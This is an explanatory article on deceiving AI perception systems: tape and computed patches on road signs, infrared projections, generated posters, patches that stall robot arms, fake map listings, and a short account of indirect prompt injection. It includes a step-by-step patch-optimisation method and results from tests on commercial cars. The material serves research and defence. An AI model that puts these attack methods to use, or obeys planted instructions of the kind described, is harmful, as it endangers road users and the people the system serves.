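# Deceiving AI systems by altering the physical world and public listings

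## What does it mean to deceive an AI by changing what it observes?

An AI system acts on the inputs it receives, such as camera images, sensor readings, web pages and database rows. Anyone who can change those inputs at their source can change what the system does without touching its software, and often without knowing much about how the software works. Researchers study such attacks as part of adversarial machine learning, the branch of computer security that deals with attacks on systems that learn from data. The methods range from putting a strip of tape on an object to submitting a form on a website.

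The strip of tape comes from a real test of two Tesla models from 2016, which the security company McAfee describes in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The Register (2020) reported that the researchers Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi stuck about two inches of black tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign. The camera in a Model X, which used a Mobileye chip, read the sign as 85, and the car began to speed up. The hardware is old, and Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions of the camera deal with the problem, but the case is still useful because it is easy to follow from end to end.

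For example, someone could add a nonexistent locksmith to a public map by entering a trade name, a phone number and a street address where there is no shop. Later, a person locked out of their flat might ask their phone for the nearest locksmith and call that number.

### From the world to a decision

In both cases, information about the state of the world comes in through a sensor or a form, the system keeps a record of it, and a person or a machine makes a decision from that record.

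A car may keep its record of a sign for only seconds. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. Three of them kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed the spot, even when the researchers had hidden the sign for a minute beforehand. But a sign can also enter a record that lasts for years. Google uses AI to read speed limit signs in Street View and third-party images, and 9to5Google reported that the company also licenses short dash-cam clips to update its road data. Google's *How AI and imagery build a self-updating map* describes a pilot in which AI and an operations team take the limit from a photo of the sign and update the map. Cars can then use that limit, since Google lists adaptive cruise control among the car functions that Maps information can serve. So a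 misread sign could in principle slow down or speed up a car whose own camera never saw it. McAfee did not test this, and the operations team is there partly to stop such mistakes.

In the locksmith example, the record is a business directory. Google Maps Platform gives outside developers access to information on more than 200 million places, so one false entry can appear in products whose developers never saw the original submission. AI also writes to the directory as well as reading from it. The Decoder described a Google plan to update 20 million business listings automatically within six months.

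The Tesla and locksmith cases go wrong at different points. The Tesla's software made an error when it turned a picture into a number, so a better vision model would have helped. In the locksmith case, no software makes an error. The directory stores exactly what somebody typed and the phone reads it back correctly, so a better vision model would not help the person locked out of the flat.

How an error spreads through a system matters as much as where it starts. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) divides an automated vehicle into layers that include localisation (finding its place on a digital map), perception, planning and control. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that small errors grow as they pass through such layers, because perception software rarely passes its uncertainty to the planner. A camera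 system with very low confidence in a reading of "85" may pass on only the number. For this reason, *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, proposes judging attacks by whether an error in perception leads to an unsafe plan or action, and not by wrong labels alone. McAfee's test meets that standard because the car accelerated.

### Two things people call a world model

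The road map and the business directory are both stored world models, lasting records of the world that an AI system writes and reads. A robot's memory of where things are in a room is another. Researchers also use "world model" to mean a predictive world model, which is a neural network that predicts what will happen next in a scene.

To repair a stored world model, a person who finds the false locksmith can delete that entry. This doesn't work for a predictive world model, because what it has learned is spread over millions or billions of numerical weights. An attacker can show a predictive model a misleading scene, which affects the prediction made from that scene, or corrupt its training data, which affects every later prediction that relies on what the model learned from that data.

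### Evasion, data poisoning and indirect prompt injection

The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, dated March 2025, sorts attacks by several criteria, including the type of AI system, the attacker's goal and the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. The stage distinguishes evasion from data poisoning.

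In an evasion attack, the attacker changes what a trained model observes so that it gives a wrong output, without changing the model. McAfee's tape is an example, because removing the tape removes the fault. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts part of the data that developers use to train a model. The fault is then part of the model and remains wherever the model is used, even if nobody alters what it observes.

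Indirect prompt injection applies to systems built on language models. These models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text meant only as data can work as a command. An attacker plants instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads it while working for someone else follows them as if they came from its user. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this user is often the victim.

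People call all of these "poisoning", in the everyday sense of spoiling a source that others draw from. A taped sign, a false listing and a booby-trapped web page all fit that sense. NIST uses the word loosely too. Under indirect prompt injection it lists "knowledge base poisoning", in which an attacker slips a document into the database that a chatbot consults, although no training takes place. The strict sense, which covers only attacks on training, is worth keeping because the repairs differ so much. Somebody can clean a sign in a minute, whereas undoing poisoned training means finding the bad examples and usually training again.

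The line between evasion and data poisoning blurs when a company keeps training its model on incoming data. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter, expecting the filter to learn from them. Tape on a speed limit sign could serve as either kind of attack. It is evasion when it fools a finished model, and it becomes data poisoning if the operator later adds a photo of the sign to its training images labeled with the wrong speed.

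The fake locksmith fits none of the three definitions well, because no model misreads anything, nobody needs to retrain one, and the listing contains no instructions. The attacker has what NIST calls resource control, meaning power over material that a system reads while it runs. The listing is ordinary fraud that reaches an AI system as well as people, but it would become indirect prompt injection if its description included a hidden command.

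### What the attacker changes

NIST's taxonomy covers attacks on machine learning in general. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI systems with bodies, sorts attacks by the part of the system they affect, such as perception or planning. For attacks that begin outside the software, it is more useful to sort by what the attacker has altered, because this also determines whether the resulting data is false.

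| What the attacker changes | Example | Is the resulting data false? |
|---|---|---|
| An object's appearance | Tape or a computed pattern on a road sign | The image is accurate; the model's label for it is false |
| Readable text | Words on a board in front of a robot | The words are really there; what they claim may be false, and a command is neither true nor false |
| The arrangement of real objects | Genuine objects placed so that they suggest a wrong conclusion | True item by item, but arranged to mislead |
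| A sensor's surroundings | Hot air beside a weather station's thermometer | True of the air at the sensor, false of the area it stands for |
| A public record | A listing for a business that does not exist | False from the moment somebody submits it |

Only the public record contains a falsehood from the start. In the other cases, the camera or thermometer works correctly, and testing it would reveal no fault. Sensor spoofing is a related attack that feeds false data directly into the sensor. *From bits to atoms* describes an attacker who fires laser signals at a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to make it detect an obstacle that isn't there.

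The tape is a less clear-cut case than it looks in the table. Mobileye replied, in a statement carried by Arkansas Online, that such a modification can also fool human drivers. If so, using the tape is more like forging a sign than exploiting a quirk of machine vision. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a vision model err when the pattern is in view. It is a clearer case of machine error because people looking at the same object still recognize it.

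According to Fortune (2020), Mobileye also said that autonomous vehicles would not rely on cameras alone and would have crowd-sourced maps as a further check. The map is an independent check if its speed limit comes from the local authority's own files, but not if the limit was compiled from other cars that drove past the same taped sign. Against these attacks, corroboration means checking a report against sources that could not all have been altered by the same act.

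### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume they do in order to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to give it inputs and observe the outputs. Recent digital black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 of these queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Sending that many is easy over the internet but very tedious if each query requires changing a sign and driving past it.

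A transfer attack avoids this problem because the attacker builds it against a model that is open to study, then tries it on a different, unknown one. It often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories. Wang and colleagues chose transfer attacks for their tests on cars because manufacturers keep their sign-reading software closed and nobody has a general way to reverse-engineer it.

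Real attackers tend to be less sophisticated than these examples may suggest. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing anything. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some by people wearing masks. To post a fake business listing, an attacker needs to know what the form accepts but nothing about any model.

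### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually sum up an attack by its success rate, the share of trials in which it has its intended effect. The rate means little unless readers know what counted as a trial and as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) critiques a comparison between two ways of getting the chatbot Llama 2 to comply with harmful requests. One method's 89% success rate came from picking the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the other's 31% came from a single answer to each. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

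Their examples are all chatbots, but a car approaching a sign also gets many chances to read it. If the car stores a sign after detecting it once, a hiding attack, which makes a system miss a real object, has to work every time, while an appearing attack, which makes a system report an object that is not there, has to work only once. Suppose an attack works at any one moment with probability *p*, and the car has *n* such moments before it passes the sign. If the moments were independent, a hiding attack would succeed with probability *pⁿ* and an appearing attack with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one half and ten moments, that is about 0.1% for hiding and 99.9% for appearing.

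Successive video frames are not independent, so the real gap will vary from case to case, but Wang and colleagues give a similar example. In it, a hiding attack and an appearing attack each fool the model in 50% of frames, yet against the whole system the hiding attack fails completely and the appearing attack succeeds completely. Earlier papers generally averaged over frames and would have reported both as 50%.

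The number of trials matters too. Wang and colleagues ran each test three times, more than earlier tests on commercial cars, but an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three runs. The measured success rate also depends on who decides what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge with 80% accuracy can report attack success rates of 60% and 46% for two systems whose true rate is 50%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

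### Error or attack

Before testing altered signs, Wang and colleagues drove each car past unaltered ones. The car displayed the sign correctly in all three runs for every sign type it supported. This control lets them attribute a later miss on an altered sign to the pattern rather than to the car.

Outside a test, there is seldom a control for comparison, and AI systems make many mistakes without anyone deceiving them. Ma and colleagues mention driving systems that misclassified pedestrians or missed obstacles in rare light or weather, with fatal results. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such failures from their taxonomy because no adversary took part. Much smaller errors can also happen without an adversary. A map may show the wrong speed limit because the council changed it last week, and a listing may lead to an empty shop because the locksmith retired.

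These cases look like attacks if one sees only the output. Calling something an attack requires evidence that somebody altered what the system observed and meant to mislead it. That evidence usually comes from outside the model, such as tape on a sign, a listing's edit history, or a person who stood to gain. Removing the alteration and running the system again can show that the alteration caused the error, but it cannot show intent, since a sticker put up for fun may cause the same error. Detecting tampering by inspecting the input is also hard. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is, in general, as hard as building a model that classifies them correctly.

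## How can a printed pattern make a camera system see the wrong thing?

A vision model receives a picture as a list of numbers, at least one per pixel, and turns them into a score for each label it can assign. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that the model gets it wrong but a person would still get it right. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) dates the first prominent report of the effect to 2013. The early examples were image files. Producing the same effect with a printed sheet of paper in front of a camera took several more years and a different way of computing the pattern.

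### Many small changes

The simplest model that shows the effect is a linear classifier. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight, adds the results, and labels the picture a stop sign if the total is above zero. Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, the weights have an average size of 0.1 (some positive, some negative), and a photo of a stop sign scores +5.

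An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.001 on average, so 10,000 of them lower it by 10, to −5. The classifier no longer detects a stop sign, though no pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1, random changes of 0.01 typically shift the score by about 0.1 (0.001 × √10,000), a hundredth of the shift the attacker causes. So a model can handle grainy photos well and still be easy to attack.

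For small changes to their input, neural networks often behave roughly as if they were linear, although they are not. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train them, can also compute how much the score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. That number, the gradient, plays the same role as the weight in the example. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed this linear explanation in 2015. It is useful for building attacks but may be incomplete, and Ji and colleagues write that no explanation of why adversarial examples work is widely accepted.

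### A few large changes

Nobody can adjust every pixel in a passing car's camera by 1%. A sticker does the opposite: it changes few pixels, but by any amount. Ji and colleagues write the patched picture as

*x*′ = *m* ⊙ *δ* + (1 − *m*) ⊙ *x*

where *x* is the original picture, *δ* is the content of the patch, *m* is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel.

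In the linear example, a mid-grey pixel's value can change by 0.5 in either direction, which shifts the score by 0.05. A patch of 200 such pixels, or 2% of the picture, can therefore shift the score by 10. An attacker who covers the pixels with the largest weights needs fewer pixels, so researchers often search for the best position as well as the best pattern.

### Why the pattern fails when printed

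A pattern computed this way fits one exact grid of pixels. If the camera's movement displaces the picture by a single pixel, each change in the first example is multiplied by the neighbouring pixel's weight instead. If neighbouring weights are unrelated, the shift of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, as with random noise. Real networks are usually less brittle, but they have the same problem.

Viewing conditions and printing can also distort the pattern. It looks squeezed from an angle, and from far away several of its details land on one camera pixel and average out. Sunlight and shade change its brightness and contrast, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can. Researchers often add a penalty called a non-printability score, which steers the computation away from colours the printer can't produce. Ji and colleagues use a simpler method that discourages very dark and very bright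 values.

### Expectation over transformation

In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues published a more general remedy, called expectation over transformation. The attacker stops looking for a pattern that works in one picture and looks for one that works on average across many simulated views. For an attack with a chosen target label, this means finding the patch *δ* that maximises

E[log P(target | *T*(*x*, *δ*))]

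where *T* is a randomly drawn view of the scene with the patch in it, P is the probability that the model gives to the target label, and E is the average over all the views.

The logarithm heavily penalizes views in which the attack fails completely. Suppose one patch gets a probability of 0.9 in nine views and 0.001 in the tenth, while another gets 0.6 in all ten. The first has the higher average probability (0.81 against 0.6), but the method selects the second because its average log-probability is higher (−0.51 against −0.79).

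The optimisation then goes like this:

1. The attacker chooses a model to work on and a target label, and starts from a random or plain patch.
2. A program draws a handful of random views and renders the patch into each, rotated, resized and relit.
3. The model processes every view, and the program records the log-probability of the target.
4. Backpropagation gives the gradient for each patch pixel in each view, and the program averages these gradients. Changes that help in one view and hurt in another mostly cancel, so what survives is whatever helps in most of them.
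5. The program moves the patch a small step in that direction, pulls the colours back into the printable range, and returns to step 2 with fresh views.

Ji and colleagues use four views per step and minimise the score of the correct label, since they want any wrong answer rather than a particular one. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, use no gradients. Their program arranges small squares on the sign at random, swaps some of them each round, and keeps the new arrangement only if the model's scores move in the desired direction. This requires access to the model's output scores but no knowledge of its internal workings.

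The attacker also has to decide which views to simulate, and here the two groups differ a good deal.

| Condition | Ji and colleagues | Zimmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Angle | Rotation up to 15° either way | Perspective up to 35° either way, rotation up to 6° |
| Distance | Size from 0.9 to 1.1 times the original | Signs as small as 18 × 18 pixels |
| Light | Brightness from 0.8 to 1.2 times, contrast from 0.9 to 1.1 times | Lightness up to 20% either way |
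| Alignment and movement | Not simulated | Shifts of up to 5 pixels, motion blur |

A wider range of variation is not always better for the attacker. Zimmer and colleagues included only effects they could justify, because a pattern that has to work under too much variation is hard to create.

### The first physical attacks

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle from many angles. Around the same time, researchers at Google introduced the adversarial patch, a printed sticker that, when placed next to a banana, made a classifier report a toaster. The sticker did not depend on the object beside it, so an attacker could print it once and use it in many scenes.

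In the most often cited result involving cars, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and got a classifier to read it as a speed limit sign. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), they were the first to show that road sign recognition is vulnerable to a physical attack. They trained the pattern on many photos of real signs, corrected for printer colours, tested it from 1.5 to 12 metres at angles of up to 15°, and filmed it from a moving car.

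These attacks targeted research models, and the ones used for signs were small. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) recommends trying new attacks on a broader range of models, including more robust general-purpose image classifiers. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a small physical retest along these lines. The researchers computed two paper bars with Eykholt's method and stuck them on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of its surface. They then photographed the sign once from each of four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four ordinary models got 6 of the 16 readings right. After training with the researchers' own more robust method, the same four designs got 12 right. The sample is very small, but it suggests that the older sticker method still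 works on newer designs and that training can remove a good part of the effect.

### Patches that people might overlook

Road users can easily spot and report stickers across the middle of a sign. Ji and colleagues therefore confine the pattern to a thin ring along the sign's edge. The ring takes up less than 10% of the picture on average, and a neural network generates it to match the sign's colour and texture.

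In the digital test, on 265 pictures of Chinese signs, the attack's success rate peaked at between 80% and 92%, depending on which of four models it targeted. These are the best values from 100 rounds of training, so they make the attack look somewhat more effective than it is. For the physical test, the researchers printed patterns built against one small model on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. All four models read every unaltered print correctly, which made these prints a good control. With the ring added, the model used to build the attack failed in 78.3% of cases and the other three in 43% to 52%.

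The attack succeeded less often as the phone moved away, even over this one metre. The researchers attribute this partly to the small size of the prints. Another reason may be that none of their simulated views blurred the picture. Viewing a sheet of A4 from 1.5 metres is also very different from viewing a road sign from 30 metres.

It is also uncertain how noticeable the ring is. Ji and colleagues measured this with image-similarity formulas rather than by asking people. They penalised colour differences only above 12, even though they describe differences of 10 or more on the same scale as clearly noticeable.

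Another approach is to make the patch look like an ordinary picture. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) made such patches with a generative network and tested them in front of the camera of a QCar, a small research vehicle. The patches lowered the detector's confidence in its stop-sign detections across the distances, patch sizes and positions they tested.

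A patch can lower a detector's confidence without making the car miss the sign, though. *RACF* (2026) tested a later version of the same vehicle while it drove and braked for itself. The researchers overlaid a patch on the detected stop sign for half a second to three seconds, just as the car should have been braking. With 30% or 60% of the sign covered, confidence dropped, but the detector still picked up the sign occasionally. This was enough for the car to brake every time, so the attack success rate was zero.

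### Patterns from image generators

Those attacks make a system misread or miss a real sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, an appearing attack in which a poster that looks like street art or a logo makes a detector report a sign that isn't there.

DiffSign uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The attack adjusts the model's inputs rather than the poster's pixels, so every candidate is still an image the model could generate. The objective favors images that a detector mistakes for the target sign and that also match a written description, such as a ghost painted on a board. Matching the description keeps the word "STOP" from appearing in the image.

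The physical test used posters 60 cm square, filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The poster imitating a 5 km/h limit worked in at least 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The stop sign poster worked in 85.4% of frames in sun but only 47.8% at night.

DiffSign's biggest advantage is that it transfers to detectors it was not built for, which matters when an attacker cannot study the target model. In a digital comparison with 1,000 simulated scenes, an older attack that directly adjusts pixels succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was built for, but between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time on seven others. DiffSign succeeded 82.2% of the time on its own detector and between 42% and 100% on the others. Ma and colleagues say the reasons for this transfer remain poorly understood. (The next section covers their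 tests of the posters on two production cars.)

In another experiment, they generated stop signs with one feature removed at a time and showed them to 100 people and to a detector. Without the text, only 19% of the images still looked like stop signs to people, but the detector accepted 82%. It accepted 62% without the shape and 69% without the colour. If several detectors rely mainly on a red octagonal shape, a picture with that shape and colour but without the word could fool many of them at once.

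In a separate survey of 121 people, 21% took the DiffSign image for a real stop sign, which is low enough for the attacker's purposes. But only 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life, so the posters did not entirely fool people either.

### Light that people cannot see

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. Many cameras have a filter that blocks it, but Zimmer and colleagues report that carmakers often leave the filter out because of its cost and because it makes the camera worse in the dark. An attacker can then draw on a sign in near-infrared, making marks that the camera detects but passers-by don't.

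Zimmer and colleagues shine an infrared flashlight through a printed transparent film onto the sign, using equipment that costs under $50. They ran physical tests with a camera without a filter and research models, at a light level of about 1,000 lux. Indoors, all ten patterns for each type of attack worked. Outdoors, eight to ten patterns per type worked, including all ten meant to make the models mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. When they drove past at 10 and 30 km/h, the attacks succeeded in 80% to 99% of frames.

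Daylight is the main obstacle to this attack. In simulations with German signs, attempts to produce a particular wrong label succeeded only 1% to 10% of the time at 5,000 lux. Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on the cloudy day of their poster test and 18,000 in sunshine. The attack therefore seems suited mainly to dusk, night, tunnels and car parks.

Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, use a spinning arm of infrared lights, which a camera records as a glowing disc or as sectors of one. The attacker can switch the lights on by remote control for one particular car. The attack needs dim conditions because the camera's shutter has to stay open for a full turn of the arm, and in bright daylight the exposure is too short.

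The researchers tested 12 models on real signs at 5 to 20 metres, and the models made far more mistakes at the longest distance than at the shortest. Two of the models had been used to choose the disc's position. Of the other ten, eight made no mistakes about the stop sign at 5 metres with a full disc, and two erred in fewer than 10% of frames. With two sectors, eight again made no mistakes at that distance, but the other two misread 17% and 54% of frames. At 20 metres, at least eight of the ten were wrong in every frame with either shape. A car approaching the sign might therefore misread it at first and correct itself later. Whether that is dangerous depends on planning and braking software, which the experiment did not include. In five slow drives through an indoor car park, with a smaller display on a 30 km/h sign, seven models misread between 23% and 98% of frames.

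The study has unusually good controls. With the arm spinning but the lights off, the models labelled nearly all the images correctly. With the lights on but the disc in a badly chosen place on the stop sign, errors at 5 and 10 metres stayed below 6%. The simulation that Kühr and colleagues used to choose the position therefore contributed to the attack's success. It was much worse at predicting which wrong label the models would give, largely, they think, because the real camera recorded the sign's red differently. When they fitted an infrared filter to the same camera, the attack stopped working altogether.

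### Patches that steer a robot arm

The attacks on road signs all try to make a model output the wrong label. A vision-language-action policy is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It has no label in between, so an attacker can target the movement directly. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Hidden in Plain Sight* with an attack called DURA, which makes natural-looking patches that push a robot towards an action the attacker chooses, such as standing still.

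DURA adds noise to a harmless picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove it in steps. After each step, the program adjusts the picture slightly to make it more likely to cause the robot to perform the chosen action. It then mixes in 20% of what the harmless picture would have looked like at that stage, to keep the result from drifting into visible noise. As in expectation over transformation, a single patch has to work across many camera frames, positions and instructions.

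If the attacker can see inside the policy, they can use gradients to work out how to adjust the picture. If not, the program tries 2,048 random variations of the picture, observes which movements the policy predicts for each, and adjusts the picture away from the variations that took the robot further from the target action. It repeats this 100 times, so one patch takes more than 200,000 queries. That is feasible with a copy of the policy on the attacker's own computer, but hardly with somebody else's robot.

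The attack's success rates come from a simulator and count every run in which the robot fails its task, for whatever reason. The policy OpenVLA failed 23.5% of runs with no patch, 39.5% with a harmless patch in view, and 86% with DURA's patches, which were built without access to the policy's internals. The patch's hidden content therefore accounts for about 47 percentage points, and the rest comes from the robot's own unreliability and the distraction of a picture on the table. On the longest tasks, the difference between DURA's patches and the harmless one was only 13 points (80% against 67%). The effect was clearer on a second policy, π0-FAST, which failed 20.8% of runs with the harmless patch and 100% with DURA's.

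Han and colleagues list another set of results, including a 79.3% failure rate for OpenVLA, under the heading "physical". They use that heading because the model that made the patches was trained on recordings of real robots. They still ran the tests in the simulator.

Han and colleagues did run one test with a printed patch and a real robot arm, a Franka, whose task was to put a slice of bread into a basket. Without the patch, the arm finished the job. In another run, the arm stopped when they placed the patch in view, carried on when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stops, since the policy and the instruction stayed the same throughout. The researchers report no success rate for the real arm, so we don't know how often the attack would work outside the simulator.

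## Do altered signs fool cars that are on sale?

Altered signs sometimes fool cars that are on sale, but much less reliably than tests on research models suggest. In the broadest published test, Wang and colleagues tried three known attacks on four recent car models. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. Newer attacks, including posters that make a car report a sign that isn't there, have done better on a few other cars.

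### Early tests on Teslas

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes one of the first physical attacks on a car on sale to the public. The researchers put small stickers on the road, and Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, mistook them for lane markings and steered into the oncoming lane. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, three stickers were enough. The team had earlier found that the system coped well with broken or partly covered lines. This ability to recognize a lane from fragments may also have made it easy to mislead with a few false markings.

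Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to. It mentioned security updates from 2017 and 2018, but these dealt with another part of the research, in which the team hacked the car's software and steered it with a gamepad. Tesla mentioned no change that would stop the stickers from working.

McAfee published its speed limit test a year later. The researchers began with four computed stickers that had fooled their own webcam-based classifier, and the Tesla misread the sign almost at once. They then removed stickers to see when the effect would stop. The car still misread the sign when only the strip of black tape was left, so it didn't take a computed pattern to fool it. The car sped up only if the driver double-tapped a lever to set the cruise control to the detected speed limit, and the testers braked long before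 it reached 85 mph.

McAfee told both companies about the problem in autumn 2019, and neither announced plans to fix the cars already on the road. The newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 car did not seem to make the mistake, though McAfee tested it only briefly. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* points out that Tesla stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. Tesla's newest cars did not appear to read speed limit signs at the time of McAfee's research. McAfee called the work "highly academic".

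Other testers showed cars fake signs. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes a drone that projected a speed limit sign onto a building, causing a Mobileye 630 Pro to change the limit it reported to the driver from 30 to 90 km/h. The device can't control the car. InsideEVs reported that ordinary fake signs changed the speed limit on a Tesla Model 3 and made it register stops that did not exist.

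Each of these tests involved one or two vehicles and a method that had worked. They show that such failures are possible, but not how often attacks published by researchers would work on cars those researchers had never tried.

### The test of four cars

To find out, Wang and colleagues looked for published hiding attacks that had already worked in the physical world on models they weren't built for. They found three: RP2, from Eykholt's group, which also made the well-known stop sign stickers; SIB, from Zhao and colleagues; and FTE, from Jia and colleagues. None of the groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt RP2 and FTE worked about as well as the originals on the research models they were built for, and the rebuilt SIB worked better.

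The researchers computed two versions of each pattern, each against a different public research model, and put them on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They tested four cars from a list of five: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They do not say which four, under an agreement with the manufacturers. One car could read both kinds of sign, one could read only stop signs, and two could read only speed limit signs, which makes five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two versions of each, there were 30 combinations.

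The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove towards it at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit just after passing it, which is when a driver needs the information. No map contained these temporary signs, so map data could not have helped the cars.

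| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate on the cars was 6.67% (2 of 30), compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the original papers mostly counted frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives.

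Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, and each worked in all three runs. That car still read the 25 mph sign correctly under every attack. One of the successful attacks was RP2, which had transferred worst in the original papers. FTE had transferred best and had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it fooled none of these four. A high transfer rate on research models therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether an attack will work on a particular car. The researchers don't know why this car's stop sign reader was so easy to fool. They suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that it may use an older design.

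Three runs provide little evidence about any single combination, but the 28 combinations that always failed are more informative together, because they add up to 84 drives without a success. If each had a 4% success rate, the chance of at least one success in those drives would have been 97%.

It is less clear how far the result extends to other cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that it covers at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. They used the total sales of all five brands on their list, including one they didn't test, so the estimate assumes that one model represents everything its brand sells.

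Most of the stickers had no effect on the cars, though they are cheap and easy to make. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the researchers work, emphasized how cheap and easy "sticker attacks" are when it announced the study.

### How cars remember signs

The cars' memory for signs, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization, may partly explain this. Many object-tracking programs remember a detected object for up to about three seconds, but three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it. Showing a sign to a parked car for one second was enough for the car to remember it. The fourth car, which reads only stop signs, forgot the sign within 20 seconds in every run.

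Such a memory can make a hiding attack much less likely to succeed and an appearing attack much more likely. If a car gets 20 independent chances to read a sign, a hiding attack with a 90% success rate at each chance works on only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of drives. A false sign that the car has a 10% chance of accepting each time fools it on 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of drives.

Wang and colleagues' own measures allow for the fact that an attack works better at some distances than at others. They divide the approach to the sign into *n* equal stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ. For a hiding attack, the estimated success rate over the whole approach is

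SysHA = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)^(*d*/*nvt*)

where *d* is the distance from which the car can normally read the sign, *v* is its speed, and *t* is the shortest time it must see the sign in order to store it. The number of chances is *d*/*vt*. For an appearing attack, the estimate is one minus the probability that every chance fails:

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)]^(*d*/*nvt*)

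The time a car needs to store a sign, *t*, is unknown, except that one second was long enough in the tests. The researchers therefore average over values of *t* from 0.05 seconds to one second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. Over the 30 metres they measured, this gives the car from about two chances to more than 50. The example with 20 chances corresponds to a car travelling at 30 mph with a *t* of about 0.11 seconds.

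A hiding attack can fail because it works poorly over just one range of distances. On the research model it was built for, RP2 worked in nearly every frame from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. Its average success rate over all distances was 56.8%, but the SysHA estimate was 6.6%.

The same calculation can change which of two attacks looks stronger. Zhao's group published a hiding attack and an appearing attack, and the hiding attack fooled the model in more frames. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the appearing attack scored higher, with 87.6% against 45.1% on the models the attacks were built for and 64.2% against 12.4% on other models.

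The formulas still treat the chances as independent, although a pattern that fools a camera from 20 metres will probably fool it from 19 metres too. When successes cluster, hiding attacks do better than the formulas predict and appearing attacks do worse, so the real gap between them is probably smaller.

Memory alone also can't explain the results on the four cars. The car that forgot stop signs resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that two attacks fooled remembered the signs. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as one potential major factor.

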